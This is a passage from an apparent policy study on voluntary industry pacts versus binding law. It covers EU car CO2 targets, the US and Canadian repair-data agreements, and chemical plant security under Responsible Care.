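The makers blamed weak demand for economical cars, safety and pollution rules that added weight, and governments that had not introduced the promised tax incentives. Each explanation has some truth, but the one about weight is the weakest. Before signing, ACEA had told the Commission that other rules might push the average up to 192 g if makers did nothing about it, and it still promised 140 g. The Japanese and Korean makers faced the same rules in the same market and made larger percentage cuts, although they started higher.

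The tax argument is stronger, because governments did fail to act together. The Commission proposed CO2-based car taxes again in 2005, and IEEP thought the proposal unlikely to become law in anything like its original form. But the 1998 deal had envisaged tax measures mainly to help reach 120 g, and the makers missed the less strict target of 140 g.

The events of 2008 come closest to testing the demand argument. Average emissions in the EU fell by more than 3 per cent, the largest drop since monitoring began, as makers introduced fuel-saving versions of existing models under names such as BlueMotion and Econetic. T&E's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes these versions to the coming law, record oil prices and new CO2-based car taxes in several countries. Oil prices and taxes affect demand, which supports the industry's point that buyers respond to price. But the Commission's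 data showed no substantial shift to smaller cars that year, which suggests that makers could have sold more efficient versions of the same cars earlier. One year of data is not enough to separate the effect of the law from that of the oil price.

### The fight over who would pay

By 2005 T&E's *Car Industry Failing on Climate Change Commitments* was calling for binding limits. In August 2006, after publishing the 2004 figures, the commissioners for industry and the environment jointly told the makers to try harder and mentioned possible legislation. Months of lobbying and infighting inside the Commission followed, which its president, José Manuel Barroso, ended by backing a law. On 7 February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose binding limits.

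Its proposal came in December 2007 and reopened the argument that the makers had avoided in 1998. The Commission wanted to give each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. In the final regulation, the target for a maker whose cars weigh *M* kilograms on average is

target = 130 + 0.0457 × (*M* − 1,372)

A maker whose average car weighed 1,572 kg could emit 139 g of CO2 per km, and one at 1,172 kg only 121 g. The slope of the line, 0.0457, set how much more heavier cars could emit. A flat line would have given every maker the same 130 g target and hit the German luxury makers hardest, while a steeper one would have required more of companies such as Fiat and PSA. The European Union argued in the regulation's preamble that weight correlates with emissions and that a weight-based target would preserve a varied car market.

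France and Germany dominated the talks among governments, Britain and the Netherlands resisted weakening the text, and Parliament's environment and industry committees disagreed. The industry lobbied mainly to delay the limits and reduce the fines, and it partly succeeded on both. The goal formally remained 120 g, as the Commission had wanted, but engine technology now had to achieve only 130 g. Better tyres, more efficient air conditioning and biofuels were to make up the difference. Parliament voted for the compromise on 17 December 2008, and the regulation followed in April 2009.

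The EU phased in the 130 g limit. In 2012 a maker had to count only 65 per cent of its new cars towards its target, so it could leave out the dirtiest ones. The share rose to 75 per cent in 2013, 80 per cent in 2014 and 100 per cent in 2015. The European Parliament's *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars* (2009), a summary of the act, explains that legislators wanted to respect the industry's production cycles. Until 2018 the penalty per car was €5 for the first gram over the target, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 5 g would owe €235 million. From 2019 every gram cost €95, so the same miss would cost €475 million. As further concessions, each car emitting under 50 g counted as 3.5 cars at first, and small makers could apply for easier targets.

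The terms were not harsh for the makers. They had missed 140 g in 2008 and now had until 2015 to reach 130 g, which required cuts of about 2.4 per cent a year from the 2008 average, hardly more than the 2.2 per cent they had volunteered in 1998. The main change was that the Commission would now publish each maker's result every year, using data that governments already collected, and charge makers that missed their targets. Bjerregaard had warned in 1997 that legislators would divide the target among the makers if the industry couldn't, and about eleven years later they did.

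### Faster on paper than on the road

Between 2000 and 2006, the average CO2 emissions of new cars in the EU fell by about 1.1 per cent a year, from 172 g/km to 161 g/km. Between 2006 and 2015 they fell by about 3.3 per cent a year, to roughly 120 g/km, well below the industry's 130 g/km limit. The faster decline began before any maker owed a fine, which fits the idea that firms respond to a law they expect, but the recession and changes in the oil price in those years may also have contributed.

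These are laboratory figures, and the gap between them and emissions on the road widened over time. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9 per cent more CO2 on the road than in the test in 2001 and about 42 per cent more in 2015. If that is right, a 30 per cent fall in the official average over those years was a fall of only about 8 per cent in real driving. A fine based on test results gives makers a strong reason to improve those results. The pledge also relied on test results, but gave makers less incentive to exploit this weakness. The EU has since changed the test and now collects fuel consumption data from devices on board new cars, but the gap persists for plug-in hybrids, which according to T&E emit on average six times as much as in official tests.

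Average emissions from new cars next fell sharply when stricter targets took effect in 2020. The European Commission reports that they dropped by 28 per cent between 2019 and 2024, mostly because of electric cars.

### The binding targets give way

In 2023 the EU tightened the law again and required new cars to emit no CO2 from 2035, but it has since been loosening the rules. The limit for 2025 was 93.6 g, and several makers risked large fines. In April 2025 the Commission proposed to judge them on their average over 2025 to 2027 rather than each year, so that a maker could miss its target in one year and make up for it later. The change became law on 17 June, less than three months after it was proposed, whereas the original limits had taken nearly five years to go from announcement to their first binding year.

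In December 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the 100 per cent cut required in 2035 with a 90 per cent cut, measured from 2021. Makers would have to compensate for the remaining 10 per cent with low-carbon steel made in the EU, or with synthetic fuels and biofuels. This would keep some petrol and hybrid cars on sale. In October 2026 France and Germany reached a compromise that tied the 2035 rules to a "Made in Europe" policy (Euronews, *France and Germany deal links 2035 car rules to ‘Made in Europe’*, 2026). On 4 November the Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 to go further, with a cut of 87.5 per cent, steel credits that could count for up to 7.5 points more, and a 2030 target for vans of 35 per cent instead of the 50 per cent in existing law (The Brussels Times, *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure*, 2026). A December plan would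 drop the duty to compensate for the last 10 per cent (Euronews, *EU moves to water down car emissions rules after Franco-German push*, 2026). Until Parliament and the governments agree on a text, the 100 per cent target remains the law.

Legal targets can slip, as voluntary ones can, when the industry is in trouble and the governments of car-making countries take its side. Under the pledge, the makers fell 12 g behind without anyone having to decide anything. To loosen the law, however, the Commission had to publish a proposal with specific numbers, and elected politicians had to vote on it. Even the loosest version proposed would require far more than the makers ever volunteered.

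ACEA, the association that made the 1998 promise, is also asking for more time under the law. It wants to replace the three-year averaging with two five-year periods, 2025 to 2029 and 2030 to 2034. A maker that exceeded its emissions limit in 2030 would then have until the end of 2034 to make up the difference.

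## Repair-data agreements in the United States and Canada, 2002 to 2026

Unlike European car makers, who missed a target that anyone could check, car makers in North America seem mostly to have kept their promise to sell independent garages the same repair information that their own dealers get. Voters and legislators still passed repair-data laws, largely because cars had begun sending data straight to the manufacturer, which the promise barely covered.

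*Vehicle Repair*, a March 2024 study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes three things a mechanic needs besides spare parts to fix a modern car: information such as wiring diagrams and repair manuals, data from the car such as the error code behind a warning light, and a scan tool to read that data, generally through a socket inside the car. The mechanic may also have to reprogram the car before it will recognise a new part. All of this starts with the manufacturer, whose franchised dealers compete with independent garages for the work. Businesses other than dealerships take about 70 per cent of what Americans spend on their cars after buying them (a figure that includes car washes), so dealers would have a lot to gain if independent garages lost access to the data.

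In the American repair agreements, car makers bargained with an unusual partner, the repair trade, whose associations would otherwise have been campaigning for a law. In Europe they had bargained with the Commission, which could propose a law if they failed. Lyon and Maxwell modelled how industry pre-empts campaigners, but in the American case some of the campaigners signed the deal.

### From Congress to the Massachusetts ballot

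The dispute began in California in 1999, according to *The History of Right to Repair*, an account from the side of the aftermarket (the companies that make, sell and fit parts after a car leaves the showroom). The state's air regulator had issued a rule that only certified technicians, in practice those at dealerships, could work on a car whose engine warning light was on. Two aftermarket groups went to the state legislature, which passed a law in their favour in 2000. They were the Automotive Aftermarket Industry Association (AAIA), whose members make and sell parts and tools, and the Coalition for Auto Repair Equality (CARE), which represents parts chains such as AutoZone and NAPA. In 2001 their allies in Congress introduced a bill to extend the principle to the whole car, but the car makers and the dealers' association blocked it.

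In September 2002, the car makers' two trade associations and the Automotive Service Association (ASA), which represents repair shops, told Congress by letter that manufacturers would voluntarily give independent shops the same service information and tools as dealers. ASA then opposed the federal bill, but AAIA and CARE kept campaigning for it. The part of the repair trade that still backed the bill included large retailers with money to spend.

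After nearly six years without success in Congress, the aftermarket groups tried New Jersey and Massachusetts, which they saw as friendly to consumers and where car makers had no significant presence. The New Jersey Assembly passed a bill by two to one in 2009, but it stalled in the state Senate. The Massachusetts legislature was also slow, so the campaigners petitioned to put the question to voters. The petition led the aftermarket groups and the car makers to agree on a text, which the legislature passed on 31 July 2012, too late to take the original question off the November ballot. Eighty-six per cent of voters approved the question, which left Massachusetts with two repair laws.

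The ballot version banned the sale of new cars after model year 2015 unless the manufacturer gave owners and independent garages equal access to repair data. Legislators took another year to merge the two laws. The version they passed in November 2013 gave car makers until model year 2018 to meet its main technical requirement.

### What the 2014 memorandum promised

On 15 January 2014, AAIA, CARE, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and the Association of Global Automakers signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2014) that extended the Massachusetts terms nationwide. In return, AAIA and CARE agreed to oppose any new state repair bill, and not to fund or support one, until the new technical standard had been in place for two years or 2 January 2019, whichever came first.

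A Massachusetts law led to a voluntary pact for the other 49 states, the reverse of the usual order. The car makers already had to build the websites and interfaces for Massachusetts, so offering them elsewhere cost relatively little and spared them a series of slightly different state laws. In the joint announcement, Mike Stanton, the head of Global Automakers, complained of "a patchwork of fifty differing state bills" (Sheehan, 2014, *Automakers and Aftermarket Move to Preserve Consumer Choice in Auto Repair*). The memorandum also discouraged states from passing their own laws on the subject by letting any car maker withdraw from it in a state that did.

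The two car makers' associations together covered most of the market. The Alliance's 12 members included General Motors, Ford, Toyota and Volkswagen, and Global Automakers' members included Honda, Nissan, Hyundai and Kia. Each company confirmed its own commitment by letter, so an individual firm could break the promise, which was not true of the European CO2 pledge. Tesla belonged to neither association.

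Each maker agreed to sell owners and independent garages the same diagnostic and repair information that its dealers had for cars from model year 2002 onwards, in the same form, with subscriptions by the day, month or year. It also agreed to sell them diagnostic tools with the same capabilities as the dealers' tools. Makers could withhold trade secrets, and garages had to obtain the information for resetting anti-theft systems through a separate secure channel.

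The memorandum set no prices. It required "fair and reasonable terms" and listed eight factors that might help determine them, including what dealers paid, what other makers charged, what garages could afford, and inflation. A maker could count the cost of preparing and distributing the information but not of developing the car's computer. The memorandum didn't specify how to weigh the factors. Even the price a dealer pays can be a problem for a garage, because the dealer spreads it over every car it services while the garage may see that brand twice a month.

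From model year 2018, carmakers had to let garages reach a car's diagnostic system with an ordinary computer. They could use an adapter that met one of two published standards, put the whole system on a display inside the car, or provide a direct connection such as a USB port. They could still develop their own special tools if they also sold them to independent garages.

A garage that couldn't get what it needed had to complain to the maker in writing, and the maker had 30 days to fix the problem. The garage then had 30 days to appeal to a panel of two members from the car makers' side, two from the repair trade and an independent mediator as chair, which had another 30 days to decide. The process could take two months even if the garage appealed immediately, which was too long for a customer's car to wait, so it was better suited to complaints about a maker's general practices than about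 a particular repair. The panel had no power to fine anyone, and a complainant who still disagreed with the maker could take "whatever legal measures are available".

### How the memorandum treated wireless data

The four associations anticipated telematics, and their memorandum excluded telematics services with one narrow exception. Makers had to share wireless repair data only if they gave it to dealers, a mechanic needed it for the repair, and the garage couldn't get it through the ordinary tools. The memorandum's wider promise also depended on dealers' access, entitling garages to whatever dealers got.

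With telematics, a car maker can use repair data without passing it to a dealer. For example, when a car transmits data showing that it needs an oil change, the car maker can send the owner a message suggesting a nearby dealership. The dealer has seen no data that independent garages haven't, so the car maker has kept to the agreement, but the dealer is more likely to get the job. Six of the eight car makers that GAO interviewed gave dealers no access to telematics data. The other two gave dealers some access and gave independent garages a similar level.

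To keep up with technology, the memorandum's four associations agreed to meet at least twice a year and to work together on issues that might otherwise lead to state bills. But any amendment needed the consent of all four, and the car makers had little reason to give up control of wireless data unless they feared another law. The most likely sponsors of such a law had promised not to support one until January 2019.

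### A second ballot and a second pact

In November 2020, 22 months after the truce ended, about 75 per cent of Massachusetts voters approved a second repair law. It required car makers to put a secure open platform in their cars by model year 2022, so that owners and independent garages could get repair data through telematics.

The car makers sued within three weeks through the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which their two associations had merged to form. The Alliance argued that federal law, including the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, overrides the state law. The dispute is partly about hacking. GAO had earlier found that someone who broke into a telematics system could compromise many vehicles at once, and all eight car makers in its 2024 study objected to open access. Two cybersecurity specialists told GAO that makers could probably share wireless repair data securely.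 The makers said they could do so through closed systems that they controlled, so the two sides disagree mainly about who runs the system for sharing the data.

During the lawsuit, Subaru and Kia sold new cars in Massachusetts with their telematics services switched off. In June 2023 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, told manufacturers that the safety act overrode the state law. That August it accepted that short-range wireless access might comply with both laws. A federal judge ruled against the car makers in February 2025, more than four years after the vote, and their association appealed. For most of that time, garages got little from the binding law that they didn't already have under the voluntary pact.

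Campaigners in Maine had meanwhile put a similar question on the ballot for November 2023. That July the car makers announced a new national commitment that reaffirmed the 2014 principles and explicitly extended them to electric and hybrid cars. They promised access to telematics data that a garage needs for a repair and can't get in another way. The commitment also included a panel to review problems with access, a working group on new technology and an annual review of the text. The 2014 exception for wireless data had a condition that dealers must have the data first, but GAO's summary of the new promise doesn't include that condition.

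The Alliance for Automotive Innovation signed for the car makers. ASA, which had taken the car makers' side in 2002, signed for the repair trade along with the Society of Collision Repair Specialists. AAIA, by then called the Auto Care Association, and MEMA Aftermarket Suppliers, which represents parts manufacturers, refused to sign. Both preferred a federal law. CARE, the other repair group that had signed in 2014, did not sign either. Tesla and Rivian, the electric car makers outside the Alliance, endorsed the commitment by letter.

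The 2023 commitment therefore covered more car makers than the 2014 memorandum and probably gave garages better terms, but it could not end the dispute, because the groups that had defeated the car makers in the 2012 ballot vote hadn't signed it and had promised nothing in return. Four months after the commitment, about 84 per cent of Maine's voters approved a law similar to the one in Massachusetts. The car makers sued there too, in early 2025.

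The order of events fits Lyon and Maxwell's model fairly well. The aftermarket groups already had an organisation, a slogan and a record of winning, so another campaign in a state with ballot initiatives would be cheaper than the first. As telematics grew, they also wanted more from a law, and the 2014 promise was no longer enough to keep them from campaigning. The two ballot laws demanded more than the pact did, which suggests that campaigners wanted stronger terms and were not responding to a breach.

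### Whether the car makers kept their word

GAO interviewed 51 organisations and firms for its 2024 study, including eight car makers, an association of car makers, four independent garages and ten independent repair associations. Most car makers and most repair-side interviewees agreed that independent garages had generally had what they needed since 2014. Eleven of the 14 repair-side interviewees accepted that garages did not yet need telematics data, because the diagnostic socket still provided everything they needed.

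The complaints were more specific, and nine of the 14 described trouble getting particular data, in some cases from particular makers. One technician's scan tool could not read the tire pressure system, so some customers had to go to a dealer. Others struggled to program new parts. GAO read all 238 complaints that the pact's complaints body received between December 2020 and June 2023. It found possible cases of blocked access but did not try to count them because the descriptions were too vague.

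Revenues don't show independent garages losing out to dealers either. Between 2014 and 2022, independent garages' revenues from repairs and parts grew by about 43 per cent and dealers' by 45 per cent. These totals could hide losses on the newest cars, and they end in 2022, when most cars on the road were too old for telematics to matter much. Still, they make it hard to argue that the 2020 law was a response to a collapse in garages' access to repair data.

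The repair side worried more about future access. Eight of the 14 told GAO that car makers might stop sharing data because nobody could enforce the agreements. All eight car makers said they would keep sharing it, whatever channel was used. Even if they meant it, a garage owner deciding whether to spend heavily on equipment for a new brand has to consider ten years of access, and a promise from today's management doesn't guarantee that.

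A November 2026 survey had much bleaker results. Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) reported in *Closing Shop* that 88 per cent of the independent mechanics surveyed had turned away a repair in the past year because they could not get or afford the software. They estimated that about one repair in five needs the manufacturer's software and that mechanics lose 1.25 hours each time to buying, downloading, logging in and waiting. Nationally, that would come to 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion.

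All three work for organisations that campaign for repair laws: iFixit (which also sells repair parts and tools), the US PIRG Education Fund and FULU. The 88 per cent figure counts a mechanic who turned away one job in a year the same as one who turned away a hundred. The $12 billion figure is based on mechanics' own estimates of lost time, scaled up to the whole country at shop rates of roughly $145 an hour. But the survey does show that the argument is now largely about price and wasted time, which many of the complaints concern. A maker that sells its software at a price many garages can't afford may still comply with the "fair and reasonable" clause. Wiens and colleagues want legislators to cap the price at $100 a month or $1,000 a year.

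They also found that a full set of service manuals costs thousands of dollars a year from every brand except Tesla, which was not part of the 2014 pact.

### Congress in 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a statute on access to repair data. Binding laws have come from individual states, and both Massachusetts and Maine needed a ballot measure to get one.

The aftermarket groups want Congress to pass the REPAIR Act, sponsored by Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican. It would require manufacturers to give owners and independent garages access to the data that a vehicle generates, including wireless data. A House subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote on 10 February, and the bill had also cleared a subcommittee in the previous Congress (CollisionWeek, 2026, *REPAIR Act Advances Out of House Subcommittee for Second Consecutive Congress*). In January, the Auto Care Association's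 president had asked legislators to attach it to the large highway funding bill that Congress was due to pass (Hanvey, 2026, *Testimony of Bill Hanvey*).

In 2025 the three groups that had signed the 2023 commitment (the car makers' association, ASA and the Society of Collision Repair Specialists) proposed an alternative called the SAFE Repair Act. It would turn their existing promises on repair data into law and add new rules about how shops carry out repairs. By then the car makers were fighting two state laws in court, and they probably preferred a federal law built on terms they already met to waiting for a third state law.

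On 21 May 2026, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a text much closer to the car makers' position than to Dunn's. CollisionWeek's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Codifies Industry MOUs* (2026) reports that the committee set the REPAIR Act aside and adopted a short text that would make two industry agreements binding: the 2014 memorandum and a similar one from 2015 for heavy trucks. The committee added this text to the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (H.R. 7389), which it passed by 48 votes to 1. The truck division of the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) reported that it had worked with committee staff to remove provisions it thought harmful, and that it still objected to telematics access in the draft that circulated before the vote.

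ASA's *U.S. House Energy and Commerce Committee Passes Motor Vehicle Modernization Act* (2026) describes a bill that would require makers of vehicles up to 14,000 pounds to comply with Sections 1 to 5 of the 2014 text, but not Section 6, on the complaints panel. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition regulator, would enforce those five sections. Because Section 2 excludes telematics, Congress would be writing a twelve-year-old exception into federal law at a time when almost every new car sends data to its maker. The FTC would study restrictions on telematics and repair information and report to Congress within four years.

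This would be fairly pure codification, but garages would make one real gain because a federal agency could penalise a maker that broke the promise. In a statement on the day of the vote, the Auto Care Association (2026) called the FTC's new authority "welcomed and critical" but said the text as a whole fell short of what garages need. Dunn was more critical, telling SEMA News in *U.S. House Committee Advances Legislation to Enact Right-to-Repair Provisions* that the committee's version "fails to protect consumers, independent repair shops and aftermarket manufacturers". He hoped to widen it on the House floor.

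| Text | Wireless repair data | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 memorandum | Excluded, unless dealers have it and a garage can't otherwise do the repair | Complaints panel without penalties |
| Massachusetts law, 2020 | Open platform in new cars | Binding, but in litigation since 2020 |
| 2023 commitment | Promised if a repair needs it and no other route exists | Review panel without penalties |
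| REPAIR Act (not passed) | Same vehicle data for owners and independent garages | Would be binding |
| H.R. 7389 (not passed) | 2014 exclusion stays, with a study within four years | FTC, with civil penalties |

By early November the full House had neither debated nor voted on the highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, with which the committee's bill was meant to pass (Davis, 2026, *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*). Davis thought a vote unlikely in the fewer than 20 working days left before the new Congress. In September Congress had extended the existing highway programmes only to 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*), and supporters such as Stratmann (2026, *Trump backs the freedom to fix. Now Congress must act*) urged legislators to add the repair text before that deadline. If they don't, both repair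 bills will lapse in January and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control the House, and Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair its transport committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act, so the shorter repair text may well return.

The White House has been more supportive of the right to repair than of any particular bill. On 29 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on the "freedom to fix". It told the Environmental Protection Agency to clarify what owners may legally do to their cars' emissions systems, speed up approval of non-original emissions parts, and consider more lenient enforcement against people who restore a car to its factory configuration. It did not address diagnostic software or repair data, as Carscoops' *The White House Wants To Make It Easier To Fix Your Own* (2026) noted.

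According to WJR's *Trump Claims GM, Ford Want to Limit Repairing Personal Vehicles* (2026), Mary Barra of General Motors and Andrew Frick of Ford met Trump earlier that month and discussed a possible bill, and he told reporters afterwards that they wanted one "that prohibits people from fixing vehicles". Trump's description doesn't match the alternative that the car makers had supported in public.

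### Canada's voluntary standard

Canada's agreement grew out of a bill in Parliament. In early 2009 Brian Masse, an opposition member from the car-making city of Windsor, introduced Bill C-273, which would have amended competition and environmental law to make car makers share diagnostic and repair information with independent garages. Few private members' bills, which are those not introduced by the government, become law in Canada, but in May the House of Commons sent this one to committee by a large majority.

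That September, the two Canadian car makers' associations signed the Canadian Automotive Service Information Standard (CASIS) with the National Automotive Trades Association, which represents garages. The car makers promised independent garages access to service information, tools and training comparable to what dealers had. Masse's bill never reached a final vote. Parliament had made a credible threat to legislate, the industry responded within months, and the threat ended, much as Segerson and Miceli would predict.

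CASIS covers the companies that belong to the two associations. Tesla belongs to neither and did not sign. The standard dates from 2009, before most cars had a wireless connection. The Automotive Industries Association of Canada, which represents the parts trade, has argued for years that a voluntary agreement that covers neither telematics nor Tesla is out of date. Some Canadian businesses also have an interest in the American agreements, because Heavy Duty Aftermarket Canada signed the 2015 truck memorandum that H.R. 7389 would make binding.

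Quebec acted first, passing a consumer protection law in October 2023 against planned obsolescence, the practice of designing goods to wear out early. Most of the law concerns goods in general, such as household appliances. But it also requires car makers, including both Tesla and Ford, to give owners, long-term lessees and the repairers they choose access to a car's data for diagnosis, maintenance and repair.

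The federal Parliament followed in 2024 with two amendments that apply to many kinds of product. In June it changed the Competition Act so that the Competition Tribunal can order a supplier to provide the means of diagnosis or repair to a business it has refused. In November it changed the Copyright Act so that people may break a digital lock to diagnose, maintain or repair a product. Neither puts a general duty on car makers. A garage or the Competition Bureau has to bring a case against a particular supplier, and permission to break a lock is of little use to a garage without the tools or skill to do it. Outside Quebec, CASIS is still the only general promise that covers car repair data.

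### Threat, coverage and outcome

In both countries a law or a bill produced the pact, and the pressure then eased. American campaigners agreed to a truce with an end date, after which they were free to return to the ballot. Canadian garages had no equivalent, because Canadian voters can't put a binding national law on a ballot. Campaigners there need a legislator to take up the cause and a government willing to let the bill through. This probably explains much of the difference in timing. Massachusetts voters replaced the 2014 memorandum in their state less than seven years after the car makers signed it, while CASIS lasted 14 years before Quebec passed its law.

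The share of manufacturers taking part explains less. Nearly every large manufacturer joined in both countries, and Tesla was the obvious absentee in each. The Massachusetts and Maine laws required something new of every car maker. If holdouts had driven replacement, one would expect the campaigns to have focused on Tesla, or the laws to have done little more than extend the pact to it. Tesla's endorsement of the pact in 2023 made no visible difference to the vote in Maine. The absences that mattered were on the repair side, where the groups able to organise a ballot had stayed out.

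In Massachusetts and Maine, people with a direct stake in car repair wrote laws specifically about cars, and car makers have fought those laws in court ever since. In Quebec, a wider movement against disposable goods led to a bill that also covered car data. Car makers could have settled every complaint under CASIS and still not stopped that bill, which was mostly about other products.

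## Chemical plant security in the United States: signatories who asked for a law

American chemical companies that had already joined a voluntary pact were among those calling for a law. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, their trade association required members to assess and protect their plants, but most American plants holding dangerous chemicals belonged to non-members. The association built its security rules into Responsible Care, the industry's safety programme, which had a weak record in the United States.

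### Responsible Care in its first decade

In 1984 a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, reportedly killed about 3,800 people. It also damaged chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Industry polls showed that most Americans didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Jennifer Nash, who studies industry codes, notes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts.

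The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which later became the American Chemistry Council (ACC), adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, several years after the Canadian industry, and made it a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices, on matters such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning with neighbours. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, called for continuing reductions in waste but didn't say how large, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

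American members, unlike Canadian ones, had no outside inspectors. They graded their own progress once a year, and each company's chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme but had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish one another.

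### Members improved no faster than outsiders

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but the participants were large and owned about a third of the plants.

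The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which manufacturers must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Because some chemicals are far more harmful per pound than others, King and Lenox gave more weight to those for which a smaller accidental spill triggers an emergency response under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

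They then estimated how much a plant would normally emit, given its size, its branch of the industry and the year. A plant's score was the gap between this estimate and its actual emissions, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size. This stopped a firm from looking clean just because it made industrial gases instead of synthetic fibres.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to take part, as were firms that concentrated on chemicals and firms that polluted more than others of their size and type. After 1990, members improved their scores more slowly than outsiders did, by about 0.045 a year, or roughly a ninth of the standard deviation in firms' yearly changes. In absolute terms, outsiders' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, and members' by less than 2. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions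 fell by nearly half over the period, so members were improving too.

King and Lenox blame the lack of sanctions. They argue that a poor performer can join to look respectable and then relax, because outsiders can't easily tell it from a conscientious member. Their evidence that poor performers join for this reason is mixed. Firms that joined after 1990 polluted more than those that stayed out, but so did firms that left, and dirty firms did not rush to join. Most of the 1990 participants were in the programme because they already belonged to the association.

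The finding that members improved more slowly is less secure than the finding that they improved no faster. The first finding disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that can detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. The study covered emissions, so it could miss progress on accidents or worker safety. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped most among firms that hadn't joined, by drawing campaigners' attention to them.

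King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this probably needs well-informed outsiders who can check members and punish them. Industry leaders had already admitted by 1998 that the results were disappointing. Terry Yosie, speaking for the programme in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes. The association also told every member to have independent auditors certify its headquarters by December 2005. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had played a direct role in improving the programme. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on the original study and two later ones to discuss the same weaknesses, along with free-riding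 by firms that never join. The original study's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification helped.

### The security code and the other 14,000 plants

In June 2002 the association added a security code to Responsible Care. Companies ranked their plants by how hard they would be to attack, how many people an attack could harm and how attractive they were as targets. They then assessed each plant's weak points by an approved method, installed measures to fix them, and had an outsider such as an insurer, a fire officer or the local police confirm that the measures were in place. The most dangerous plants had to finish by December 2003. Nobody had to check whether the companies had chosen the right measures.

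GAO's *Homeland Security* (2003) reported that about 15,000 sites held enough of at least one of 140 dangerous chemicals to fall under the federal rules on accidental releases, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces. The association's members ran about 1,000 of these sites, or 7 per cent, so its voluntary pact left out the rest. At 123 of the 15,000 sites, the worst possible release could expose more than a million people to toxic gas, and at about 700 it could threaten at least 100,000 people.

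The number of plants is a crude measure of danger, since a large chlorine works can threaten far more people than a farm supplier's ammonia tank. But an EPA official told GAO that the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals were at sites that used them, such as waterworks, fertiliser depots and refrigerated food warehouses, rather than at the factories that made them. Some of those industries had their own security guidelines, but EPA officials estimated that all the voluntary programmes together covered only a portion of the 15,000 sites.

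The code seems to have worked fairly well by the association's own standards. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2006), all 135 member companies had assessed their physical security by October 2005, and almost all had had the improvements verified. Two smaller associations had similar rules, and the chemical distributors' association had expelled 20 companies for failing its wider safety programme. Most of these figures came from the associations themselves, though. Reporters and activists got into chemical plants every year from 2001 to 2005, including some that belonged to ACC members. In a 2004 union survey of workers at 189 plants, only 44 per cent thought their company's preventive measures were effective.

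### From fighting a law to supporting one

The industry opposed legislation at first. *New controls on chemical plant security sought* (Government Executive, March 2003) reported that the industry had so far defeated attempts to give the EPA oversight of plant security. The EPA thought existing law might already allow it to regulate, but it expected companies to sue and preferred that Congress pass a new law.

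By then the government no longer considered the voluntary programme sufficient. GAO later told Congress that in October 2002 the heads of homeland security and the EPA had both stated that voluntary efforts alone could not assure the public that the industry was prepared. In February 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) praised the companies that had acted and argued that all 15,000 sites should have to do what "many industry leaders" were already doing. DHS was proposing to make existing voluntary practice mandatory, and its only criticism of the signatories was that there were too few of them.

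The association had less to gain from resisting because the administration was asking for a law and members of every Congress were introducing bills. By 2005 it was backing federal legislation. GAO found that many of the people it interviewed, including industry representatives, agreed that Congress should set requirements but disagreed about their content.

Cost gave signatories one reason to want a law. ACC members reported spending about $2 billion on security between September 2001 and 2005, or roughly $1 million for each of their 2,000 or so plants (GAO's earlier count of 1,000 included only those under the accident rules). A rival outside the association could skip this spending and charge less. In the earlier ten-firm example, seven signatories would prefer a law that spread the work evenly. But competition explains only part of the support for a law here, because chemical manufacturing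 accounted for just 19 per cent of the processes under the accident rules. Water works and farm suppliers, which made up much of the rest, were often the industry's customers, so binding them would not remove any competitor's advantage.

The danger of being blamed for another company's disaster better explains why members asked for a law. Every chemical company had known of this danger since Bhopal. Industry officials told GAO in 2003 that they worried about non-members, and that if some plants did nothing, people might lose faith in voluntary programmes altogether. Only a government could make the 14,000 non-member sites act, and members could do little to reduce the total risk alone. If all 15,000 sites had the same risk of a successful attack, and members halved it at their own 1,000, the total risk would fall by about 3 per cent. It might fall by less, because terrorists can choose a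 target and would have reason to pick a plant with no guards.

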